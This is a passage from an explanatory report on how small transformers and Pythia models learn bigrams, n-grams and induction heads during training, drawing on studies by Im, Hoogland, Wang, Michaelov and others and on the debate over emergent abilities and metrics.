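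For the attention matrices, the bound is so loose that a matrix of zeros would satisfy it, and taking more steps doesn't help. A second version of the theorem allows small random starting weights but requires a learning rate of at least $1/T$, and the bound is then at least about 1,160 times the coefficient. The starting weights must also be extremely small, with a standard deviation of at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ in the example, which has a vocabulary of 3,000.

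The proof is strongest for the order of learning. When the weights start at zero, the first training step produces exactly the bigram mapping and leaves the value and attention matrices at zero. We mostly need experiments to tell whether the later formulas describe real training.

### Tests on trained models

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on 65,536 excerpts from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared each learned matrix with its leading term by cosine similarity, which ignores size. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for every matrix throughout 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

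They also used a learning rate of 0.05 to see what happens later in training. After 30 epochs, all similarities were still at least 0.9. After 100 epochs, they were above 0.7, and the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The initial loss matches a uniform guess among 3,000 words, since ln 3,000 is 8.006.

Each training step used 2,048 excerpts, so 100 epochs took 3,200 steps. The theorem covers only five steps at the lower learning rate and none at the higher, so the agreement in these runs is an empirical finding. It is strong early in training but weaker by the end of the faster run, because at a cosine of 0.7 the leading term accounts for only about half of a matrix's squared length.

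Im and colleagues then removed the leading term from one matrix at a time in the model trained at the higher rate. Without the bigram component of the output matrix, the loss rose from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than a uniform guess. Removing the leading term from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, depending on the layer. Removing it from an attention matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012 nats. Corpus statistics clearly matter to this model's predictions, but the 8.29 overstates the direct path's contribution, because everything the attention layers add also passes through the output matrix. The experiment also doesn't compare the model's loss with that of a plain bigram table, so it doesn't show how much of the fall from 8.00 to 5.35 corpus bigrams could achieve alone.

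The other test used Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary transformer whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. It has feed-forward layers and many heads per layer, so its weights can't be compared with the formulas directly. Im and colleagues instead fed it one token at a time and measured how similar different tokens' vectors were at each layer. They compared these similarities with the ones implied by the leading term of the value matrices, using counts from 100,000 web texts, and made a corresponding comparison for attention.

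Early in training, the agreement was very strong at all layers, except for attention in the first layer. It then declined gradually, beginning in the earlier layers. This suggests that the account applies to a realistic architecture, but it tests the claim about pair frequencies only indirectly. The comparison used the leading terms of the value and attention matrices, which combine bigrams with longer-range co-occurrence. It did not check whether Pythia's predictions matched corpus bigrams.

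Im and colleagues remark that these features change the model's text output only slightly. Under the theorem, a pair that makes up 1% of the corpus has a score of about 0.00025 after five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, which raises its probability by only about 0.025% of its starting value. The bigram term lowers the average loss by at most 0.00025 nats over those five steps. The theory therefore gives the direction in which training starts, but most of the improvement comes thousands of steps later.

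### Why a product of factors produces a plateau

Im and colleagues' theory predicts that a model learns corpus bigrams smoothly from the first step, with no sudden gain. But their output matrix is a single table. In an ordinary transformer, the direct path is a product of two matrices, the embedding and the unembedding, and a product can learn very differently from a single table.

The difference can be seen when training a single number $w$ toward a target $s$, with error $(s-w)^2/2$. Gradient descent with a small learning rate follows $dw/dt = s - w$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Starting from zero, $w$ rises fastest at the beginning and is halfway to the target at $t = 0.69$, whatever the target is.

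Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case in which $w$ is a product, $w = ab$. The gradients are then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

Each factor's speed depends on the size of the other. If both are close to zero, neither can change quickly, even though the error is large. If they start out equal, their product follows

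$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - w)$$

and reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s - w_0}{w_0}$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value. The curve has the shape of an S. Growth is slow at first, speeds up as the factors reinforce each other, and slows down again near the target.

With $s = 1$ and $w_0 = 0.001$, the product reaches half height at $t = 3.45$. With $s = 0.1$ and the same $w_0$, it takes until $t = 23$. The stronger association also rises more steeply, taking 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its height, while the weaker one takes 22. Starting closer to zero lengthens the wait but not the rise. If $w_0$ is one millionth and $s = 1$, the product takes 5.8 units to reach 10% instead of 2.4, but the rise to 90% still takes 2.2. Small starting weights can therefore make a smooth process look like a long failure followed by a sudden success.

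Saxe and colleagues derived this for networks with several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. In a network with two layers of weights, the relationship between inputs and outputs splits into modes, each of which pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength $s$. Under suitable starting conditions, the modes grow independently and the network learns the strong ones first. The formula approximated simulations that started from small random weights reasonably well. A nonlinear network trained on the same task behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues caution that this similarity probably depends on the task.

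They used squared error instead of the loss that language models train on, but the early growth is the same with either. While a model's predictions are still close to uniform, the gradient for a bigram table is the bigram mapping $\bar B$, so an embedding and unembedding that start small amplify the modes of $\bar B$ in order of strength, strongest first. In the four-token language, for example, $\bar B$ has two modes, with strengths of 0.31 and 0.09. The stronger one, which the model would learn first, is mainly the alternation between A and the other tokens. The weaker one is mainly the preference for B over C and D.

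A real corpus has many modes of different strengths, and each rises at a different time, so their sum is smoother than any single curve. Corpus bigrams can produce a visible drop in the average loss only if one mode accounts for much of the possible gain or many modes of similar strength rise together.

Circuits can follow the same kind of curve with a longer wait, because they depend on more factors. An attention head is useful only if it attends to the right place and also writes the right thing there, and several matrices have to cooperate to achieve this. For a product of $k$ equal factors, the same calculation gives

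$$\frac{dw}{dt} = k\,w^{2-2/k}(s - w)$$

With four factors and $s = 1$, a product that starts at 0.001 reaches half height at $t = 15.5$, compared with 3.45 for two factors. If each factor starts at the same size as in the two-factor example, the product starts at one millionth and takes about 500 units of time to reach half height. Real heads consist of matrices, which can be partly right from the start, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the delay can grow. They help explain why a deeper network would take so long to begin improving, which the viewer asked about.

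Both a factored bigram table and an induction head can produce an S-shaped curve, so the curve's shape is poor evidence about what the model is learning.

### Thresholds in accuracy

Corpus bigrams can also look sudden because of the way researchers measure them, since top-1 accuracy stays constant until one token overtakes another.

In the four-token language, suppose that a model's predictions are a mixture with weight $\lambda$ on the corpus bigrams and $1-\lambda$ on the unigrams. After A, the mixture gives A a probability of $(1-\lambda)/2$ and B a probability of $(1+\lambda)/4$. B overtakes A when $\lambda$ passes 1/3. After any other token, A is the most probable throughout, and this is correct. Accuracy is therefore 50% for every $\lambda$ below 1/3 and 75% for every $\lambda$ above it. The loss is

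$$1.213 - \ln(1 + \lambda)$$

which falls steadily from 1.213 to 0.520. Between $\lambda = 0.32$ and $\lambda = 0.34$, it falls by only 0.015 nats, while accuracy makes its entire jump.

This effect is so strong because the language has only one place where the top choice changes. Natural text has many contexts, which cross their thresholds at different times, so average accuracy rises in many small steps. A jump is more likely on a narrow test whose items all depend on the same association.

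### The dispute over metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a related argument in 2023 about models of different sizes. Other researchers had reported emergent abilities, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as capabilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once model size or compute crosses a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

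A metric can make steady improvement look sudden even without a sharp threshold. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% and then 35%. Most of the gain in correct answers comes in the second step, although the per-token probability rises by 0.2 in both.

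*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that some tests have too few questions to detect early progress. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. A larger test would show that the rate is above zero.

The survey objects to their evidence partly because a replacement metric may reward an answer for resembling the right one in form, which doesn't show much about whether the model can do the task. It also questions their criterion for a jump. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing emergence, even though the last is far ahead of the others. The total gain of 85 points is only 8.5 times the median gain of 10 points from one model to the next.

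*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument by giving training checkpoints two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability the model assigned to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer. All three measures began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the delay, because the probability and the Brier score are continuous. But the paper plotted the measures against training loss instead of time, so a sharp bend doesn't establish that the model changed quickly.

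*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, starting from different random seeds, and tested them on longer sums. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly. The clusters remained when a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, replaced exact matching, so they reflect real differences between runs. An average over many runs can therefore rise because a larger share of them succeed, which a single training curve would not reveal.

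The case closest to the induction bump comes from *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports that several continuous measures jumped together, including the average word length and vocabulary of the model's output. The paper presents this as evidence of a real reorganization inside the model. Agreement between measures makes it less likely that the jump is a quirk of one metric. But the measures would also jump together if they all depended on a single component that rose along an S-shaped curve, so their agreement doesn't establish that the underlying change was discontinuous.

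Schaeffer's argument is a good reason to distrust jumps in accuracy, including those that seem to show a model learning corpus bigrams. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the induction bump, because Olsson and colleagues based both the bump and the in-context score on loss, not accuracy.

### The step axis

Even a loss curve can look more or less sudden depending on the scale of its horizontal axis. Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. This makes early changes visible but compresses later training.

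A process with no plateau can seem to have one on such a scale. Suppose a model's progress towards some goal after $n$ steps is $1 - e^{-n/1000}$. Progress is fastest at the first step and slows from then on.

| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

When these steps are equally spaced, the curve is nearly flat for the first two intervals and then climbs steeply. A linear axis can also mislead, by squeezing the early steps together. If it extends to 100,000 steps, the first 1,000 take up 1% of the width, so the same gradual improvement looks like a vertical jump at the left edge.

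A logarithmic time axis also changes how S-shaped curves compare with each other. In the two-factor example, the weak association took ten times as long as the strong one to rise from 10% to 90% of its height. On a logarithmic axis, the ratio of the end time to the start time determines how wide the rise looks. The strong association rises from $t = 2.4$ to $t = 4.6$, a factor of 1.9, and the weak one from $t = 12$ to $t = 34$, a factor of 2.8, so the two rises look similarly abrupt.

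In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the in-context score rose while the number of training tokens only about doubled. This rise is about as abrupt as the one for the strong association in this example. Its speed alone doesn't require a discontinuous change in the model, and it fits a circuit whose parts gradually reinforce each other.

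## A small language model followed stage by stage

Im and colleagues' theorem covers the first few steps of training, while the induction bump comes thousands of steps later. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a small language model through this whole period. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no feed-forward layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. They kept the learning rate constant, so a change in the training schedule can't explain any of the stages.

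The vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words are split into two or more tokens. A full bigram table for this vocabulary has 25 million entries, while the embedding and unembedding together have 2.56 million weights, about three quarters of the model's weights.

### The local learning coefficient

To divide training into stages, the researchers used the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory. Suppose the weights are at a point where no small change lowers the loss. Many small changes will still leave the loss almost the same. The coefficient measures how fast the set of such changes shrinks as "almost" becomes stricter. If $V(t)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than $t$ above the minimum, then

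$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to 0}\; \log_2 \frac{V(t)}{V(t/2)}$$

With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the permitted values lie between $-\sqrt{t}$ and $\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides this range by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near the minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. In the earlier example of training a product $ab$ towards a target, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the product unchanged, so the two weights together contribute 1/2 instead of 1. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights that matter, and researchers often read it as a measure of the model's complexity.

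Nobody can compute this volume for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient. They took small random steps away from a checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and recorded how much higher the loss was on average. They then multiplied this increase by a constant, 21.7 for this model. The estimate rose by 26.4 in the first stage, so these steps raised the loss by about 1.2 nats more than before.

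The definition assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of training. The estimates were stable anyway, but the researchers have no theoretical explanation for this. They placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed curve of the coefficient was level, whether at a peak, a trough or a pause in its rise. The boundaries therefore depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and how flat the curve must be to count as a pause.

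| Steps | Main change found | Fall in loss (nats) | Fall per 1,000 steps | Change in coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Corpus bigrams | 2.33 | 2.59 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | Common n-grams | 1.22 | 0.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | 0.18 | 0.09 | −1.6 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | 0.40 | 0.05 | +8.6 |
| 17,000–50,000 | None | 0.34 | 0.01 | +1.8 |

The first 900 steps make up less than 2% of training but account for 52% of the total fall in loss. The 10,500 steps in which the induction circuit forms account for 13%. On average, the loss falls more slowly in each stage than in the one before, so the stages are not sudden drops in loss, although averages this coarse could hide a brief bend in the loss curve.

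### The bigram score

To find out what the model had learned by step 900, Hoogland and colleagues counted the bigrams in the training data and compared the model's predictions with them. If $\tilde q(t' \mid t)$ is the corpus bigram probability of $t'$ after the current token $t$, and $p(t')$ is the model's probability for $t'$ at that position, the bigram score is

$$-\sum_{t'} \tilde q(t' \mid t)\,\ln p(t')$$

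averaged over 5,000 positions in the data. This is the loss the model would have if the next token were drawn from the bigram table instead of the real text. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the table itself, which the model reaches only if its predictions match the table exactly.

The score was lowest around step 900, at 0.3 nats above this floor. At that point, for tokens drawn from the table, the table's probability is typically about 1.35 times the model's, since $e^{0.3}$ is about 1.35. The tokens that improved in this stage were mostly the second halves of words, such as "ll" after "te" and "ion" after "mot".

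The work on the induction bump lacked this kind of direct comparison with corpus counts. The result meets both conditions for a statistical explanation fairly well, because the model's outputs come close to the bigram table and do so during a large fall in loss. But a bigram table also reflects how common each token is, so the 2.33 nats include whatever the model gained from unigrams, and the score can't separate that from what it gained from bigrams.

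A low score also doesn't identify the mechanism. The direct path can hold a table of successors for the current token, but so can an attention head that attends to its own position. To tell which is responsible, one would have to remove the attention layers at step 900 and measure the score again.

After its minimum, the bigram score can rise while the model keeps improving, so a rise doesn't mean that the model has forgotten the bigrams. In the four-token language with fixed successors, a model that reproduces the corpus bigrams has a bigram score of 0.520, the lowest possible. Suppose it then learns to give the document's own successor of A a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. Its loss after the first pair falls to 0.053, but its bigram score rises to 0.956, because the bigram table still gives probability to all three successors.

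### Word order and longer sequences

Predicting from bigram statistics requires only the current token. To use the previous token as well, an attention head has to identify it among the earlier tokens. The model does this with positional embeddings, which are trainable vectors that mark each position in the text. Hoogland and colleagues set these vectors to zero at successive checkpoints and measured the loss at 13 positions, from the 1st token to the 1,000th. Until about step 900, this made almost no difference at any of the positions. After that, zeroing the vectors clearly raised the loss.

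The ablation supports the bigram explanation of the first 900 steps, because a model that already relied on three-token sequences should have done worse. It doesn't rule out a role for attention, because Im and colleagues' context mapping ignores word order and so could work without positional embeddings. Some of the remaining 0.3 nats may come from that mapping.

Once word order mattered, the model improved on common n-grams. To choose these, the researchers took the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older language model with about 50,000 tokens, and split each entry into the small model's tokens. Frequent words and word parts come early in that vocabulary, so they kept the first 1,000 entries of each length. The n-gram score is a ratio:

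$$\text{n-gram score} = \frac{\text{loss on the } n\text{th token of ordinary text}}{\text{loss on the last token of a common } n\text{-gram}}$$

The measure rises only if the model improves more on the common sequences than on other text at the same position. For sequences of three and four tokens, it rose sharply between steps 900 and 6,500. Typical gains were in words such as "Linux" and "Python", which the tokenizer splits into three or four pieces. Each test input contained only the n-gram, so the model had no earlier copy to repeat. The gain therefore comes from what the model learned from the training corpus, though some of it probably requires attention to the previous token.

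### The circuit begins before it works

The heads that would later form the induction circuit also changed during this period. Two first-layer heads ended up as previous-token heads and two second-layer heads as induction heads. For each pair, Hoogland and colleagues calculated a composition score from the weights alone:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\,2}\, W_{OV}^{\,1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\,2} \rVert\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\,1} \rVert}$$

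Here $W_{OV}^{\,1}$ determines which directions the first-layer head writes to, and $W_{QK}^{\,2}$ determines which directions the second-layer head reads from when computing its attention. The score is high if these directions overlap strongly and zero if they don't overlap at all. For the heads that later formed the induction circuit, it began to rise before step 6,500, when neither the model's outputs nor the heads' attention showed measurable signs of induction.

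This is good evidence that gradual changes can prepare for an abrupt change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the heads were already developing towards induction. Predicting a four-token sequence may also need two layers to work together, so the early connection could have helped predict n-grams first. The researchers also selected the heads by what they later became, and some pair of heads is always likely to be ahead of the others early on.

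Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the two first-layer heads began to attend strongly to the previous token in random sequences. From step 8,500 to 17,000, the prefix-matching scores of the two second-layer heads and the model's in-context score rose. On the Harry Potter passage that Olsson and colleagues had used, the model got better at predicting the tokens that make up "Dursley" after the name's first appearance.

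Together, these two parts of the induction bump run from about 0.67 to 1.7 billion training tokens. The coefficient fell slightly in the first part. Hoogland and colleagues suggest this may involve interaction between heads, but they don't know in what way the model became simpler.

### Other runs and other models

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different starting weights and a different order of texts. In all five runs, the coefficient's curve had the same first four stages, though in three of them the final stage split into two more. The curve is therefore reproducible for this architecture and data, but they warn that a model with a different architecture, data or training settings may develop differently. They also suspect that the small vocabulary made the pause at step 900 more prominent, because each pair of tokens is much rarer when the vocabulary is larger.

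Comparing the two-layer model with a one-layer model gives another check on the order of the stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two-layer model behaves first like a transformer with no attention layers and then like one with a single layer. It starts to diverge from the one-layer model around step 6,500, when the previous-token heads form, as expected if induction normally needs two layers. A single training run therefore passes through roughly the same strategies that Elhage and colleagues found in trained models of increasing depth.

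Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a task without words. Each text lists inputs and outputs of a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the next output. Every text has a new rule and the rules average to zero, so the best guess without context is always zero. The model learned this guess first and then learned to use the examples. The first stage accounted for 12% of the total fall in squared error and the second for 82%. Both this model and the language model started by learning a prediction that ignores context, but how much of the gain that prediction explains depends heavily on the data.

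### What single heads learned

A coefficient for the whole model can't show which part changed, so Wang and colleagues estimated one for each of the 16 heads by disturbing only that head's weights and holding the rest fixed. The heads' curves looked alike at first, then separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering method, the groups matched what the heads did at the end of training. The types were previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and a large remainder that the researchers call multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, and most in this model have three or four tokens.

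Second-layer heads with higher coefficients had memorized more multigrams, while those with lower coefficients followed simple procedures such as induction or bracket matching. By this measure, the induction heads are simpler than the heads that store corpus statistics. A single bigram or n-gram is a simple rule, but a model has to store thousands of them, whereas one copying rule works for any pair of tokens.

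Wang and colleagues also repeated the measurement on particular kinds of text. On computer code, the multigram heads had lower coefficients and the induction heads had higher ones. The researchers had predicted this because code often repeats names and syntax. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on the training text, but on code one coefficient was much higher than the other. When the researchers removed the head with the higher coefficient, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. These examples were selected, so they illustrate a partial specialization but don't measure its size.

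Another test used text generated by the one-layer model, which contained only patterns that a single layer can produce. From around step 6,500, all heads became relatively less sensitive to these simple patterns. The previous-token and induction heads did so because they still helped predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had taken on other roles by the end. The first-layer multigram heads also became less sensitive, and Wang and colleagues present evidence that these heads had begun to work with second-layer heads on more complex sequences. The model was therefore still reorganizing its corpus statistics during the induction bump, so copying may not account for all of the fall in loss over those steps.

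All these comparisons rely on estimates, and the true values are unknown. Wang and colleagues are more confident in the order of the heads than in the numbers.

### How discrete the stages are

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, described an earlier version of the study as identifying "discrete phases" in the model's development. A commenter replied that the phases seem only roughly discrete and have a simpler explanation. In this account, some abilities depend on several components, each useful only once the others exist. Without positional embeddings, the model can learn little beyond bigrams. As these embeddings gradually become useful, the model can learn longer sequences, and a head that attends to the previous token then makes induction possible. Each ability would follow an S-shaped curve, and no general theory of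 phases would be necessary.

A commenter raised a related doubt about whether the method would work on larger models, where many such transitions probably happen at once and their average could look smooth. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can test directly when a model becomes good at something.

One of the study's authors replied in the same discussion. The author accepted that there might be too many transitions or that the framing might be poor, and pointed to forthcoming work on the parts of a model as the response. Wang and colleagues' measurements of single heads followed in October 2024. The author also defended the coefficient, arguing that before the experiments the theory had predicted stages in which the loss stays nearly constant while the coefficient falls. Such changes are easy to miss in a loss curve, and it is hard to know in advance what else to measure.

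The language model's only example is the stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and it fits the prediction imperfectly. The coefficient fell, but the loss fell too, and faster per step than in the next stage. The rise of the previous-token heads is also visible in an ordinary attention measure. In the current version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues call the stages approximate and the evidence for a link between the coefficient and the model's development suggestive. They leave open whether one causes the other.

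The commenter's account has some experimental support from Olsson and colleagues' two-layer models, in which smeared keys made the gain from context come earlier.

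## Predicting 1,400 checkpoints from frequency, n-grams and embedding similarity

Hoogland and colleagues found that one small transformer learned corpus bigrams first, then common n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues tested whether this order holds more generally. They compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints from many training runs with three statistics: a word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and the similarity of its embedding to those of its context.

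### Models and test words

Most of the checkpoints come from Pythia, the family of public transformers that Im and colleagues also used. The researchers included ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The five smaller sizes have ten runs each, with different random seeds, and the five larger sizes have one each. Another eight runs use the older GPT-2 architecture and were trained on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages.

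The researchers also trained 18 models of their own on OpenWebText, six each of the Pythia transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network). Mamba and RWKV carry a running state from token to token and have no transformer-style attention heads. Models with the same seed received the same text at each step, whatever their architecture. Each run lasted 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

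The test words come from sentences in a third web corpus, FineWeb. The researchers chose one word from each sentence, always the fifth or later, and recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to it given the preceding words. They excluded sentences that appear in either training corpus and words that any model's tokenizer would split into several tokens. They used 77,999 words in the main analysis and a separate set of 39,474 to check the results.

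They also excluded sentences with a capitalized word after the first, which removes nearly all names. A single sentence rarely repeats a pair of words, especially when it has no names like "Mrs Dursley". The study therefore tests corpus statistics well, but it would barely detect the in-context bigrams that induction heads provide.

### Estimating the statistics

For the n-grams, the researchers counted word sequences in the corpus each model had trained on. Many five-word sequences never occur even in a very large corpus, so they used a method called Stupid Backoff. If $c$ stands for the preceding words and $c'$ for the same words without the first, the estimate for a word $w$ is

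$$\hat p(w \mid c) = \begin{cases} \#\{c\,w\}\,/\,\#\{c\} & \text{if } \#\{c\,w\} > 0 \\ 0.4\;\hat p(w \mid c') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose "she poured the hot tea" never occurs, but "poured the hot" occurs 50 times and "tea" follows it 10 of those times. The estimate for "tea" after "she poured the hot" is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. These estimates don't add up to one over the vocabulary, so they are scores rather than probabilities, but on very large corpora they work about as well as more careful methods.

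For embedding similarity, the researchers used two sets of fastText vectors, one made from Wikipedia and one from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They averaged the vectors of the context words either equally or with more weight on later words. In the weighted average, the words of a four-word context count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The weighting made little difference, but the choice of vectors mattered.

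### Three phases

The researchers first correlated the models' log-probabilities with one statistic at a time. In all the models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by those with longer n-grams in order of length. The correlations with shorter n-grams fell as those with longer ones rose, and they fell most in the larger models.

They then combined three of the statistics in a linear regression, which they fitted separately at each checkpoint:

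$$z(\ln p) = \beta_1\,z(\ln \hat p_1) + \beta_5\,z(\ln \hat p_5) + \beta_s\,z(\text{similarity}) + \varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the test word, $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_5$ are the unigram and 5-gram estimates, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the statistics don't predict. The function $z$ subtracts a variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the three coefficients are on the same scale.

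The coefficients went through three phases:

| Phase | Unigrams | 5-grams | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rise steeply to a peak | Stay near zero or dip below it | Rises |
| 2 | Fall | Rise sharply | Dips slightly with the Wikipedia vectors |
| 3 | Level off | Level off | Levels off |

Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the order was reversed for the two GPT-2 sizes. The models trained on OpenWebText usually entered each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step used only a quarter as much text, so the number of training tokens alone doesn't determine the timing.

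From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of the 18 specially trained models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. Since Mamba and RWKV go through the same phases, the order of the phases can't depend on a circuit made of attention heads. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next token may be the main cause. But they tested Mamba and RWKV only at small sizes and early in training, and similar outputs could come from different internal mechanisms.

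The regression doesn't isolate a bigram stage, because it has no separate term for bigrams. The 5-gram estimate falls back on shorter sequences when the corpus lacks a longer match, so part of its rise in phase 2 may come from bigrams. The regression also can't show how sudden the changes were, because most of the Pythia checkpoints are at step numbers that double each time.

### What the 98% measures

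$R^2$ measures a regression's fit as the share of the variance in the outcome that the predictors account for. When the unigram coefficient peaked, $R^2$ was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. It then fell sharply and levelled off, staying at 0.5 or above even in the largest models. $R^2$ was below 0.5 only in the first steps of training, up to step 128 in the smallest Pythia model, 64 in the next smallest and 32 in the others.

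The results changed little on the held-out words or when the researchers took n-gram counts from the corpus that the model had not trained on, so overfitting does not explain the high values. But this does not mean that the three statistics explain 98% of what a model learns.

The fit is best when the model is still poor. In the four-token language, a model that predicts from unigrams alone has an $R^2$ of 1, because token frequency determines all of its predictions. Yet it has achieved only 20% of the possible reduction in loss from a uniform guess. Similarly, an $R^2$ of 0.98 at the unigram peak mostly shows that the model has learned little besides token frequency.

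The regression is also unaffected by the average loss, because $z$ subtracts the mean log-probability. If a model doubled the probability of every test word, its loss would fall by 0.693 nats, but the regression would not change. $R^2$ measures how well the statistics predict differences between words at one checkpoint, not gains from one checkpoint to another.

The statistics can fit well even after a gain they don't explain. Suppose that at one checkpoint they perfectly predict a model's log-probabilities, which have a standard deviation of 3 nats. The model then learns something that makes a tenth of the words 20 times as probable, and those words have the same average frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity as the rest. The loss falls by 0.30 nats. The variance rises from 9 to 9.81, so $R^2$ is still 92%, although the three statistics explain none of the fall in loss.

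Much of the variance may also have little to do with accuracy. Raising a word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changes its log-probability as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, but only the second change is sure to affect the model's top choice. Frequency separates very improbable words from moderately improbable ones well, so it can account for much of the variance without making more predictions correct.

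Michaelov and colleagues also tested the models on standard benchmarks, including school science questions and sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The larger Pythia models began to outperform the smaller ones during the last phase, when the three statistics fitted the larger models worst. The researchers take this as a sign that these models had begun to use more complex cues. The timing suggests that much of what makes a large model useful lies in the variance that the regression doesn't explain, though it doesn't identify the cues involved.

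They also conclude that models continue to give frequent words too much probability, because the unigram coefficient stays positive even with 5-grams in the regression. The coefficient may stay positive partly because the 5-gram estimates are noisy. If a five-word sequence occurs only once or twice in the corpus, a good predictor would also take the predicted word's overall frequency into account. A positive coefficient is therefore compatible with sensible predictions as well as with a bias towards common words.

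### Separating similarity from frequency

Embedding similarity is hard to interpret because common words tend to score higher on it. With the Common Crawl vectors, similarity correlated with unigram log-probability at 0.67 to 0.69, so the two share almost half of their variance. With the Wikipedia vectors, the correlation was 0.34 to 0.35, or about 12% shared variance. A model that predicted words only from their frequency would therefore seem sensitive to meaning, especially when measured with the Common Crawl vectors.

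The raw correlations showed the pattern expected from this problem. Similarity from Common Crawl vectors correlated more strongly with the models' predictions than similarity from Wikipedia vectors did. The Common Crawl correlation peaked at about the same time as the unigram correlation, while the Wikipedia correlation peaked closer to the time of the trigram correlation.

The two corpora differ, but Michaelov and colleagues think the training method may be responsible. The Wikipedia vectors come from a method that predicts the surrounding words from a word, and earlier work suggests this produces better vectors for rare words. The Common Crawl vectors come from a method that predicts a word from its surroundings. If that method gives rare words poor vectors, these words will seem less similar to their contexts than they are.

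A regression can separate the two influences to some extent, because each coefficient measures the effect of one predictor while holding the others fixed. With only frequency and similarity as predictors, the coefficient of similarity is

$$\beta_s = \frac{r_{ps} - r_{pu}\,r_{us}}{1 - r_{us}^2}$$

where the $r$ terms are correlations between the model's log-probability ($p$), unigram log-probability ($u$) and similarity ($s$). Suppose that the model correlates with frequency at 0.95 and that frequency correlates with similarity at 0.68, as with the Common Crawl vectors. Frequency alone would then produce a correlation of 0.65 between the model and similarity, and the coefficient would be zero. If the actual correlation were 0.70, the coefficient would be 0.10. With the Wikipedia vectors, a correlation of 0.42 would give the same coefficient, because frequency alone would produce only 0.33.

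In the real data, too, most of the difference between the two sets of vectors disappeared once the researchers accounted for unigrams and 5-grams. Similarity had a positive effect that appeared within the first 10 to 100 steps and lasted for the rest of training.

This is good evidence that similarity to the context predicts something that frequency and 5-grams do not. But the regression removes only linear effects of frequency, and errors in the n-gram estimates could cause some of the influence of n-grams to be attributed to similarity. The coefficient also does not show that a model compares embeddings. A model that has learned which words tend to occur in the same texts, as in Im and colleagues' context mapping, would also give higher probability to words that are similar to their context.

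### Earlier evidence that n-grams come in order

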